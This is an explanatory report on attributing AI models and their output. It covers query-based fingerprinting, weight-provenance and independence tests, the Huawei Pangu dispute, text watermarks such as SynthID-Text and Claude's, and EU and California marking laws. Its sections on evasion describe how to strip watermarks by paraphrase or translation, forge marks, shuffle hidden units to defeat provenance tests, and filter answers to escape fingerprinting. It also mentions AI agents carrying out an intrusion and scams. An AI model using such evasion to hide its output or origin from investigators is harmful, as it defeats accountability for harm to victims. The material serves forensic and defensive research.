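A host's logs show which account made a request, but investigators don't always have those logs, and a reseller may lie about which model it is serving. Investigators then have to identify the model itself. If it is still running, they can send it prompts and compare its answers with those of known models. If they have its weights, they can compare them directly with the weights of known models, which gives much stronger evidence of where the model came from.

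### The attribution contest of 2022

*Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes an early public test of whether people could trace a model from its output. The contest began at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2022 and ran for five weeks. The organisers provided 12 anonymous fine-tuned language models, meaning models trained further on new material. Contestants could send each model text and read how it continued. For each one, they had to pick the model it was fine-tuned from out of a list of 11 public models, or answer that it wasn't listed.

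Thirteen teams entered. The winner got seven right, three teams got six, and the median team got four. Random guessing would have produced about one correct answer. The organisers' automated method also got six, but it needed 500,000 generated texts, while the winner sent 1,212 queries and the runner-up sent 168.

The top three teams all worked by hand. They asked about the current president or COVID-19 to estimate when a model's original training data ended, and prompted it in Chinese and Indian languages to see which it could continue. Some also noticed that two models were slow to load and guessed that these came from the largest parent models. That clue depended on the contest's software.

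Distinctive models were much easier to identify. Nine teams identified a model that wrote computer code, and nine identified one that repeated itself. Nobody identified the parent of a model fine-tuned on medical papers about COVID-19, and only one team recognised the model whose parent was missing from the list. Nobody had tried to disguise the models. Merkhofer and colleagues warned that reasoning by elimination would not work with a much longer list, especially if the candidates shared training data.

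The contest's founder, Deepesh Chaudhari, hoped that attribution would eventually deter people who spread propaganda with bots. He compared it to nuclear forensics, which traces smuggled material to its source, and imagined telling attackers, "We have traced this attack back to you. Stop immediately!" However, the contestants were tracing each model to the model it was derived from, not to the people running it.

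### Choosing questions that separate models

Later methods replaced the contestants' intuition with a fixed set of questions and a trained classifier. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that each model answers consistently but differently from other models. They searched about 50 candidates for the combination that worked best and settled on eight. Useful approaches included asking who created the model, asking whether climate change is real, making a harmful request to see how the model refused, and mixing several languages in one sentence.

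The investigator sends the eight questions to the unknown model. Software converts each question and its answer into one list of numbers that represents their meaning and style, and a small neural network combines the eight lists. One version of the tool then chooses the most likely model from a fixed set. Another produces a signature, which the investigator compares with a database of signatures from known models. The investigator can add models to the database without retraining the network.

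A system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation begins, can change the model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues therefore collected 60 system prompts, used half to train the network and tested it on the other half. They also varied the randomness of the answers and sometimes had the model consult documents or reason step by step. The table shows the average results for 42 models.

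| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose the right model from the 42 in training | 95% |
| Match the signature of a model included in training | 91% |
| Match the signature of a model added to the database after training | 81% |
| Decide whether a model is in the database at all | 82% |

Three questions were enough for 90% accuracy in the first task, and using more than eight added little. The tool did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, largely because it confused that model with relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which another company had fine-tuned from it. That mistake might not matter to an investigator who only wanted to identify the original developer, but it would matter a great deal if the second company's changes had caused the harm.

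The first version of the tool always names one of the 42 models, so it would be wrong about any unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The separate check for unknown models reduces this risk but is wrong about 18% of the time.

An operator can also interfere with the answers. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who replaced refusals, and any answer that mentioned the model's name or developer, with another model's answers. This cut identification accuracy by more than half, but accuracy returned to about its earlier level when the questioner switched to other types of question. An operator could block those too, but blocking more kinds of question makes a public chatbot less useful. A criminal whose agent doesn't need to answer strangers can ignore all questions from them.

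In July 2026 Tomáš Bruckner published a method that identifies models from one-word answers. A guide for buyers, *How to Verify an LLM API Is Real*, explains that a model asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100 consistently gives certain numbers more often than others, such as 42 and 73 for one model and 47 and 57 for another. A few hundred such answers can show whether a host is serving the model it advertises. Customers of the reseller that sold another model as "Claude" could have used a test like this. Checking an advertised model is easier than most investigations because the customer already knows which model to compare against.

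Finding the parent of an altered model is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran LLMmap's eight questions on 22 suspect models and ranked the possible parents of each. The true parent came first for five of the 22 and in the top three for 11. The paper proposes a competing method, and Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to recognise model versions, not to find parents. Still, the result shows that the 95% figure is a poor guide to how well LLMmap works on models that someone has deliberately changed.

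### Testing whether one model descends from another

To find a parent, investigators need to know how similar two unrelated models would be. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure this with control models, which are models that could not be the suspect's parent. The method gives the suspect, the possible parent and the controls the same short, random prompts, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious. It records only the first token that each model produces. The similarity between the suspect and the possible parent is

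μ = prompts on which both give the same token / total prompts

The investigator calculates the same share for each control and concludes that the suspect descends from the candidate only if μ is significantly higher than every control's share.

Suppose the suspect model's answers match the possible parent's on 20% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control's on 15%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear less than once in a million tests. With only 100 prompts, it would appear about 18% of the time. Using many prompts can therefore rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but not other reasons for the similarity. For example, the answers of two medical models with different parents may match each other more often than either model's answers match a general chatbot's.

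Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80% to 90% of the true parent relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were correct. The share of correct reports would fall in a search of mostly unrelated models.

Among the smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of true relationships found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported relationships that were correct from 95% to 92%. The additional prompts revealed weaker similarities, some of which had nothing to do with descent.

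The choice of controls matters even more. In the more varied of the two collections of models, fewer than 10% of the reported parents were correct with only four randomly chosen controls. Coding models, for example, need other coding models as controls, or ordinary similarities between them will look like evidence that one was derived from the other. But when the investigator already suspected a particular parent and tested only that one, almost every positive result was correct.

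These results come from models whose makers had no reason to hide the parent model. A careful misuser might alter a model to evade detection, but Nikolić and colleagues did not test models altered in this way.

### Why one recovered text is harder to trace

Investigators often start after the agent has stopped, so they can't query it. They may have a phishing email, a malicious script or a log of commands, but they didn't choose the task that produced it and usually don't know the prompt. A person may also have edited the text, or parts of it may come from different models.

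Each well-chosen question gives the investigator another piece of evidence. Suppose there are 42 equally likely models, and an answer is typically three times as likely to come from the true model as from any one of the others. After one answer, the chance that the leading candidate is right is 3 / (3 + 41), or about 7%. Eight independent answers would together be 3⁸, or 6,561, times as likely to come from the true model as from any one of the others, which raises the chance to 6,561 / (6,561 + 41), or about 99%. A long document contains more evidence than a short one, but it can't be treated as many independent answers, because the same instruction may have shaped every paragraph.

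Pasquini and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of questions matters. When they replaced their eight questions with random everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or summarising a paragraph, they could still reach high accuracy but needed more answers. Even then, they knew what each model had been asked and could collect as many answers as they wanted.

Code leaves less room for a recognisable style, because the programming language and the task determine much of what a script contains. This may be why Trend Micro could tell that an AI agent had probably written the scripts used in Brazil but couldn't tell which model. A log of actions can be even less distinctive, since most agents use the same command to list the files in a folder. The software around the agent also affects which tools it uses and in what order, so two agents built with the same software might resemble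 each other more than two agents running the same model.

An investigator could give candidate models the same task and see which one produces output similar to the output under investigation. To do this fairly, they would have to reconstruct the prompt, the tools and the agent's earlier steps, and the host would still need to offer the same version of the model. Similar results would be a useful lead but weak grounds for penalising a developer.

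### Models that answer like their teachers

Distillation can make a model resemble its teacher, the model it learned from, even if a different company developed the teacher. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that gave a wrong name or developer when asked about themselves, and attribute these mistakes mostly to training on other models' outputs. For example, OpenChat 3.5 said it was ChatGPT, and SOLAR-10.7B said it was GPT-3. A chatbot's statement about its own identity is therefore poor evidence, even when nobody has told it to lie.

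The same problem could affect more sophisticated tests. If Anthropic is right that several Chinese developers trained their models on millions of Claude's answers, those models may have picked up some of Claude's habits. A test that identifies models by their answers might then attribute harm caused by one of those models to Anthropic.

LLMmap can use a model's mistakes about its own identity, because a consistent wrong answer still helps distinguish it from other models. Phi-3-mini, for example, identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi. To recognize a distilled model this way, the investigator must have already questioned it and stored its signature. Otherwise, the closest match in the database may well be the model it was distilled from.

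Weights can help distinguish a distilled model from a fine-tuned one. A developer that distils another model can start from random weights, so the finished model may answer like its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually keeps a detectable trace of them.

### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 72 billion parameters. Such a model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller Alibaba model that uses all its parameters for every token. The group claimed that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights in a mixture-of-experts design and then trained the model further.

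In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared models using four matrices, or tables of weights, from each layer. These matrices control attention, the process by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely its values are spread. This gave each model four sequences of numbers, with one number per layer. They rescaled each sequence so that only its shape mattered, then correlated it with the corresponding sequence from another model.

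Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches in known cases of reuse, including Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly built from an ordinary Qwen model. Yoon and colleagues alleged the same kind of conversion in Huawei's case.

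Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, stating that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. That doesn't rule out copying, since Huawei could have used its own chips to continue training someone else's model.

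The accusers also found a copyright notice naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). This shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can legitimately use open-source software to run weights that it trained itself. The lab said it had followed the relevant standards in referring to other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

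The 0.927 correlation is hard to interpret. Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 between different models in the Qwen family, and treated this as normal variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. If they are right, a shared training recipe can bring two models close to 0.927 even if neither was made from the other. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledged that the patterns partly reflect a model's architecture, so a developer that copied Qwen's published design but trained new weights might produce a model with a similar curve.

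The known cases of reuse show that a copied model can score highly, but not how rarely an independent one does. To estimate that, Yoon and colleagues would have needed many pairs of separately trained models with similar designs and training methods, and their 12 models provide few. Each comparison also uses only one number per layer, and values in neighbouring layers may rise and fall together. Two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance, so treating every layer as separate evidence would exaggerate the strength of the match.

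There is still some evidence that Qwen's weights were reused. All four attention matrices matched closely, and Yoon and colleagues found another close match in the feed-forward layers, a different part of the network. Shared architecture explains the feed-forward match less easily, because the two models differ most in that part. Reuse is a plausible explanation, but the correlation doesn't show how probable it is.

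The Decoder reported that someone had deleted the analysis from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. The accusers' identities were also unclear. But both sets of weights were public, so anyone with enough computer memory could recalculate the figure or try a better test. The deletion and the unclear identities therefore matter less than they would have in Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers, where the evidence was in private logs.

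### How shuffling a network produces a p-value

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers a test, with a known error rate, of whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. It treats such models as independent even if their developers used the same training data or distilled one from the other.

The test relies on hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer of a network. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer and passes a result to the next. The order of the units in the file doesn't matter. If someone moves unit 5 to position 80, along with all its connections, the model gives exactly the same answers.

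When a developer trains a model from random weights, the starting weights and standard training methods treat every position alike, so the finished units are equally likely to end up in any order. If two developers train models separately in this way, unit 5 in one model should be no more similar to unit 5 in the other than to any other unit there. But if one developer fine-tunes the other's model, unit 5 starts as a copy of the original unit 5 and usually still resembles it after training.

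To test this, the investigator measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position. They then randomly shuffle, or permute, the hidden units of one model and measure again, repeating this T times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order is just another random order, no more likely to come first than any of the shuffled ones. With 99 shuffles, it would come first by chance in only one of 100 tests, so a first-place result (a p-value of 0.01) means that either the models share an origin or this rare coincidence has occurred.

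A p-value of 0.01 would be weak evidence in a search through thousands of models, and reaching a much smaller one would take millions of shuffles, which would be slow. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster test, which pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions. If a layer had ten units, independent models would match in every position by chance once in 3,628,800 cases (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1). Real layers have thousands of units, and results from different layers can be combined, so the p-values for related models can be extremely small.

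A correlation of 0.927 can be interpreted this way only if someone first establishes how often independent models reach it. The shuffled copies provide that comparison automatically. They have the same architecture, training data and weights as the real model and differ only in the order of their units, so those similarities can't produce a false match.

### What training must look like, and how far the trace survives

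The p-value is exact only if training treated all units alike, regardless of position. A developer that deliberately gave each unit a different learning speed based on its position would break this assumption. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, requires a more general version of the proof, but developers of language models rarely use it now. Only one of the two models has to meet the assumption, so a developer that knows how it trained its own model can test a suspect model without trusting the other company's claims.

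Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and it detected all 69 related pairs. Another 750 billion tokens of training separate one of the models, Llemma, from its ancestor Llama 2, but the shortcut still gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent. The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shared an origin with Meta's Llama 2-70B.

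The researchers also trained two models in the same way on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Across four stages of training and four versions of the test, the 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. One p-value below 0.05 is about what chance would produce in 16 attempts, and the values for related models were very different. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) provides further evidence that random starting weights leave a lasting trace, since its fingerprint still linked trained models to their own starting weights after about 10 billion tokens of training.

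Output alone was much less reliable than weights on the same 21 models. When Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next tokens, CodeLlama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did. Fine-tuning for code had changed CodeLlama's answers considerably, but comparing weights still identified Llama 2 as its parent.

A misuser can deliberately defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes little effort and doesn't change the model's answers. The test would then miss the relationship to the original model, but it would be no more likely to match an unrelated model, because the guarantee against false matches still holds.

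Zhu and colleagues' second test is designed to work even if someone has reordered a model's hidden units. In many modern models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The investigator pairs up the two models' units using one set, then again using the other. The two pairings agree if the models are related, even after reordering, but should have nothing in common if the models are independent.

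This version still detected related models when the researchers replaced each of the 32 layers in turn with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate the original. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It could therefore help in a dispute like the one over Pangu, in which only parts of a model may have been copied.

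Making the test robust in this way means that its p-value is no longer exact. On 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. This shows that false matches aren't common, but 141 pairs are too few to establish that a p-value of one in a billion occurs only once in a billion comparisons.

Other weight tests have similar limits. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect separation of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including models that developers had altered in six ways after their original training. Even with no errors among the 90 unrelated pairs, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.3% (at 95% confidence), which would be acceptable for checking one suspect but not for searching thousands of models. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares how a model's internal attention shifts when changing one word alters a prompt's meaning.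 Attention shifted in similar ways in descendants of Llama-2-7B, but differently in Qwen2.5-7B. This test still requires access to the model's internals, which a host normally keeps private.

### What a proven lineage establishes

A very small p-value shows that two models share some starting weights, but not which came first. Zhu and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a model derived from the other from two models derived from a third. Release dates can help, since a model published in 2023 can't descend from one trained in 2025. A developer might also have kept copies of its model from different stages of training, which would show how the weights developed from a random start. These copies would be better evidence than a denial in a dispute like Huawei's.

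If police seize a server that ran a scam agent and find weights that share an origin with Llama 2, they can conclude that Meta probably trained the original model. The match doesn't show that Meta did anything wrong, or who fine-tuned the copy or ran the scam, because anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 or one of its many descendants. Police would need ordinary evidence, such as the server's payment records and login history, to identify the operator.

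The police could look for the source of the fault by giving the original model and the altered copy the same tasks. If only the copy helps with scams, whoever altered it probably introduced that behaviour. If that person published the altered model under their own name, the police might find them by comparing the seized weights with public ones. If the person never published it, no public file would match exactly, and the closest match might be an innocent developer's model.

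Lineage tests are therefore most useful against companies that release weights under their own names and misrepresent where the weights came from. The company is already known, so investigators only have to prove the copying.

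## SynthID and other watermarks in AI output

An investigator may recover only a phishing email or a forum post, and a single text rarely contains enough of a model's unintended habits, or fingerprint, to identify it. A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark as the model writes. The watermark depends on a secret key, and anyone who has the key can calculate how often unmarked text would pass the watermark test by chance. Google was marking text from its Gemini chatbot by 2024, and Anthropic began marking Claude's in 2026 to comply with a new EU law.

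### How a secret key marks text

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to hide a signal in these choices. Before each choice, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to randomly divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens more likely. The lists change at each step, so the text doesn't overuse any particular word.

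The watermark has most of its effect where several words would fit equally well. Suppose two words are equally likely and only one is green. At a setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, the software multiplies the green word's odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red word a 99.9% probability, as it might for "Obama" after "Barack", the watermark lowers that probability only to about 99.3%.

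Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If a text has T tokens, of which g are green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 would score (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 times, so a platform that checked 10 million human-written posts of this length would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

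Repetition can also cause false matches. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains another green token every time it uses the full name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

They tested the method on about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The marked passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, a z-score of 8.4. With a threshold of 4, which should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked passages. Most of those it missed were predictable, typically text the model had memorised.

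### SynthID-Text's tournament

Favouring green words changes the model's probabilities, so a strong watermark can make the writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can avoid this.

SynthID-Text uses the key and the previous four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary several random scores, each 0 or 1. In a tournament with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates for the next token according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once, and pairs them at random. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The second round compares second scores, the third compares third scores, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token. Most of the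 experiments used 30 rounds.

The detector averages these scores over all the tokens in a text. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Suppose a tournament has one round and the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% probability each. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the winner's score averages 0.5. The other half of the time they differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so the average is 0.75. The overall average is therefore 0.625. The scores are random, so each word still wins half the time across many contexts, and a reader sees no preference for either.

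Google tested how watermarking affects quality by marking a random share of Gemini's answers to real users. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference. These tests are good evidence that marking doesn't bother users, but they didn't measure how well Google could recognise the marked text.

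The detection tests used smaller public models. When the researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, SynthID-Text found more marked texts than the best earlier method that also preserved quality. Its advantage was greatest when the models' answers were more predictable. A 1% error rate is reasonable for comparing methods, but far too high for accusing someone on the basis of one text. The detector can make fewer errors by returning no verdict in uncertain cases.

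### Marking the developer or the account

If every developer used the same key, a match would show only that AI was involved. Kirchenbauer's scheme is "zero-bit", the term *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses for schemes whose mark contains no message beyond its own presence.

Such a watermark can identify the developer if each developer uses a different key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from other companies' models. An investigator who doesn't know where a text came from has to try every developer's key, and each test adds a chance of a false match. With 20 keys and a 1% error rate per key, an unmarked text would match at least one key about 18% of the time. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' stricter threshold, this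 would fall to about 0.06%.

A match wouldn't identify the customer, but it would give investigators a place to start. If a scam email carried a developer's mark, they wouldn't have to ask every host, as they usually do in a canary search. Claude's mark also appears when customers use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a match would identify Anthropic as the developer but leave several possible hosts. A match could also expose a reseller passing off Claude's answers as another model's.

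A host could identify the account that generated a text by giving every customer a separate watermark key. With a million customers, it would have to test the text against a million keys, and at a threshold of z = 4, about 30 innocent accounts would match by chance. Raising the threshold to z = 6 would cut the expected number of false matches to about 0.001, but a 200-token text would then need 143 green tokens instead of 129. Unedited text marked as strongly as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test would usually have that many.

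The host could instead use one key and hide an account number in the text. Twenty bits, or binary digits, are enough to number a million accounts. In a 200-token text, each bit could determine which half of the vocabulary the software favours for ten of the tokens. If the model chose the favoured half 80% of the time, the detector would read each bit correctly about 98% of the time, but would get all 20 right only 67% of the time. One wrong bit would usually give a different customer's number. Doubling the text to 400 tokens would raise the chance of getting all 20 right to 97%.

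Account marks are possible in principle, at least for long, unedited texts. Anthropic has chosen not to use them, and says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. An account mark would remain in a customer's writing wherever they published it, which could let anyone with access to the detector link a person's anonymous posts. A host that keeps its model's outputs can instead find the account by searching them for the recovered text. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this has privacy drawbacks too, because the host has to store everyone's conversations.

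### What survives editing and translation

Editing weakens a watermark by breaking the link between each token and the ones before it. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, changing one token can remove the evidence from two, because the next token's green list depends on the one changed. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, 64% of the evidence survives (0.8 × 0.8), and a z-score of 8.4 falls to about 5.4, still above the detection threshold.

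SynthID-Text's scores depend on the previous four tokens, so the evidence from a token survives only if that token and the four before it remain unchanged. After the same edit, only 33% of tokens would still provide evidence (0.8⁵). A mark that began with a z of 8.4 would fall to about 2.8, and the detector would miss it. The edited text would need to be about 420 tokens long to bring the score back to 4. These figures assume scattered changes. Rewriting only one paragraph would weaken the mark much less.

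A full paraphrase damages the watermark more because it replaces most of the words. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a text with another language model weakens the mark, although it usually changes the text significantly. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It gives no detection rates for either, so outsiders can't tell how much editing Claude's mark withstands. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* found that detection based on the plain average score is vulnerable to one type of attack, and that a Bayesian score is more robust.

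Translation can remove a watermark or add one. A translation tool without a watermark replaces all the marked words with unmarked ones. But if Claude translates a text, the translation carries Claude's mark no matter who wrote the original, because Claude chooses its words. If another company's model wrote an extortion letter and Claude translated it, the mark would lead investigators to Anthropic. The match would be correct, but Claude would not have written the threat. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the content, and that the absence of one doesn't show that a person wrote it.

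### Forged marks and secret detectors

A forger could frame a developer by producing text that passes the developer's watermark detector. Anyone with the key could do this, because the key used to detect favoured words also shows which words to choose. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery among the known weaknesses of watermarks like theirs, along with "stealing", in which an attacker works out the pattern without the key.

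This makes it risky to let everyone check for a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed theirs so that a developer could either publish the detector, letting social media platforms run it themselves, or keep it private and answer queries. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI labs tightly control their detectors and keys. Anthropic offers its text detector to eligible organisations, including regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers, and to some business customers. A scam victim would usually need one of these organisations or customers to help check the scammer's message.

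Secrecy makes forgery harder, but it also leaves the company under suspicion to run the test, much as OpenAI controlled most of the transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer could refute a forged mark by showing that none of its models had produced the text. That would require records of its outputs, which it would not have for customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Critics would also have to trust that the records were complete.

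For these reasons, a developer's watermark is useful for deciding which logs to search, but it is poor evidence for a penalty. If the host then finds a session that produced the same text at the right time, a forger would have had to copy that text or use the account, not just imitate the watermark.

### Short messages, code and agents' actions

The watermark is weaker when the next word is easier to predict. In the one-round tournament above, the winner's average score was 0.625 when two words were equally likely. If one word has a 99% probability, the two candidates differ only about 2% of the time, and the average falls to 0.505. Equally strong evidence would then require more than 600 times as much such text. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can also reduce variety, so progress in AI may make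 text harder to watermark.

Code is predictable because a wrong symbol can break the program. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up a list of numbers, where the first few symbols largely determine the rest. Anthropic says that Claude's code generally contains less of the watermark than its prose, and that comments leave more room for it. The watermark would therefore be hard to use on the RubyGems packages, which were mostly code, unless investigators could combine evidence from many packages.

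A watermark is even harder to detect in an agent's actions. A command to list files or a request for a web page can be written in only a few ways, and the victim may see only its effect. Most of the Hugging Face intrusion consisted of actions like these. The posts on the German wiki would have been easier to test, because there were about 18,000 of them and investigators could have scored them together. But the test would have worked only if OpenAI had watermarked the agents' text, including text from any unreleased model.

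### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

SynthID-Text changes how software picks tokens from a model's probabilities, without changing the model's weights. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses that software. A company that hosts the model can watermark the output its customers receive, but a misuser running it privately has no reason to add a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open-weight models.

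A developer can put a different type of watermark into the weights by training the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase. This can help show that someone is using the model without permission, if investigators can send it the phrase. It doesn't mark the model's ordinary output, so it can't help trace a scam email recovered after the scammer has shut the model down.

### Images and signed metadata

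Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for images, as Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. Files can also carry signed metadata, a note attached to the file that records where it came from. Anthropic adds such notes to image files that Claude produces, using the open standard C2PA, and anyone can check them with a free tool.

The signature makes the note much harder to forge than a name typed into a file, because a forger would need the company's signing key. But a screenshot or a change of format can easily remove the note, whereas a watermark stays in the content itself. Anthropic's notes identify Claude but not the customer.

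Checking images for watermarks can be slow. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, said in June 2026 that fact-checkers had to upload an image to each AI provider's system separately to find out whether that system had made it.

### What the marking laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The rule took effect on August 2, 2026. The transition period for systems already on the market ended on December 2, as Jarovsky (2026) explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that doesn't comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

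The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can comply. It generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for content that can carry both. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts of up to 200 tokens (about 150 words), which include many phishing messages, don't need one. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to show that their own methods are adequate. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

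Article 50(2) requires a company to disclose that AI made the content, but not which company's AI made it. The code indirectly makes much of this attribution possible, because each provider must offer a detector for content from its own system, and a match points to that provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that police, regulators, journalists and independent researchers must have free access to these detectors without limits on volume. Providers also have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together, so that investigators don't have to try each one in turn. They could do this through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

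These duties do not include account-level tracing. The final code makes logging optional, along with more detailed information about where content came from. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, had objected to making the detailed information optional in an earlier draft. It wanted the code to require information about the tools and models used while protecting anything that could identify a person, which would have made it easier to trace content to a developer without exposing the customer.

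California's law requires more identification of the provider but covers less content. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires a hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. Morgan Lewis (2026) explained that these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, for publicly accessible systems with more than one million monthly users. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file and shows any information it finds about the system, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

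California's duties apply to images, video and audio, so they wouldn't help trace a scam email or an agent's posts on a wiki. From January 1, 2027, the state will also place duties on websites that let its residents download model weights, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. Those duties may apply to the site that distributes a model, but someone who already has the weights can still run them without a watermark.

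Signatories to the EU code promise to mark output from systems that they place on the market or put into service in the EU. That probably wouldn't include an unreleased model in an internal test, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

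## Whether naming Chinese state hackers reduced their attacks

Traceable harm by AI agents is too recent to show whether attribution deters it, but the United States has been publicly accusing foreign state hackers for more than a decade. The best-known accusations concern China's theft of trade secrets from American companies. Break-ins by Chinese groups fell sharply after the United States charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and researchers disagree about why.

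### From the Mandiant report to the Obama–Xi agreement

*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, linked a prolific hacking group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and described the theft of data from 141 victims since 2006. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 account of Chinese espionage, the report came with more than 3,000 indicators of compromise that others could check against their own records. Mcwhorter (2013) explained in *Mandiant Exposes APT1* that by publishing the report, the company risked losing much of its ability to watch the group.

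Exposure alone seems to have done little to reduce the attacks. Anderson (2014), an FBI official, said in *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* that diplomacy and public exposure had failed to curtail the hacking. Anderson was speaking at the announcement of criminal charges and so had an incentive to present the earlier measures as inadequate, but later data on break-ins support the same conclusion.

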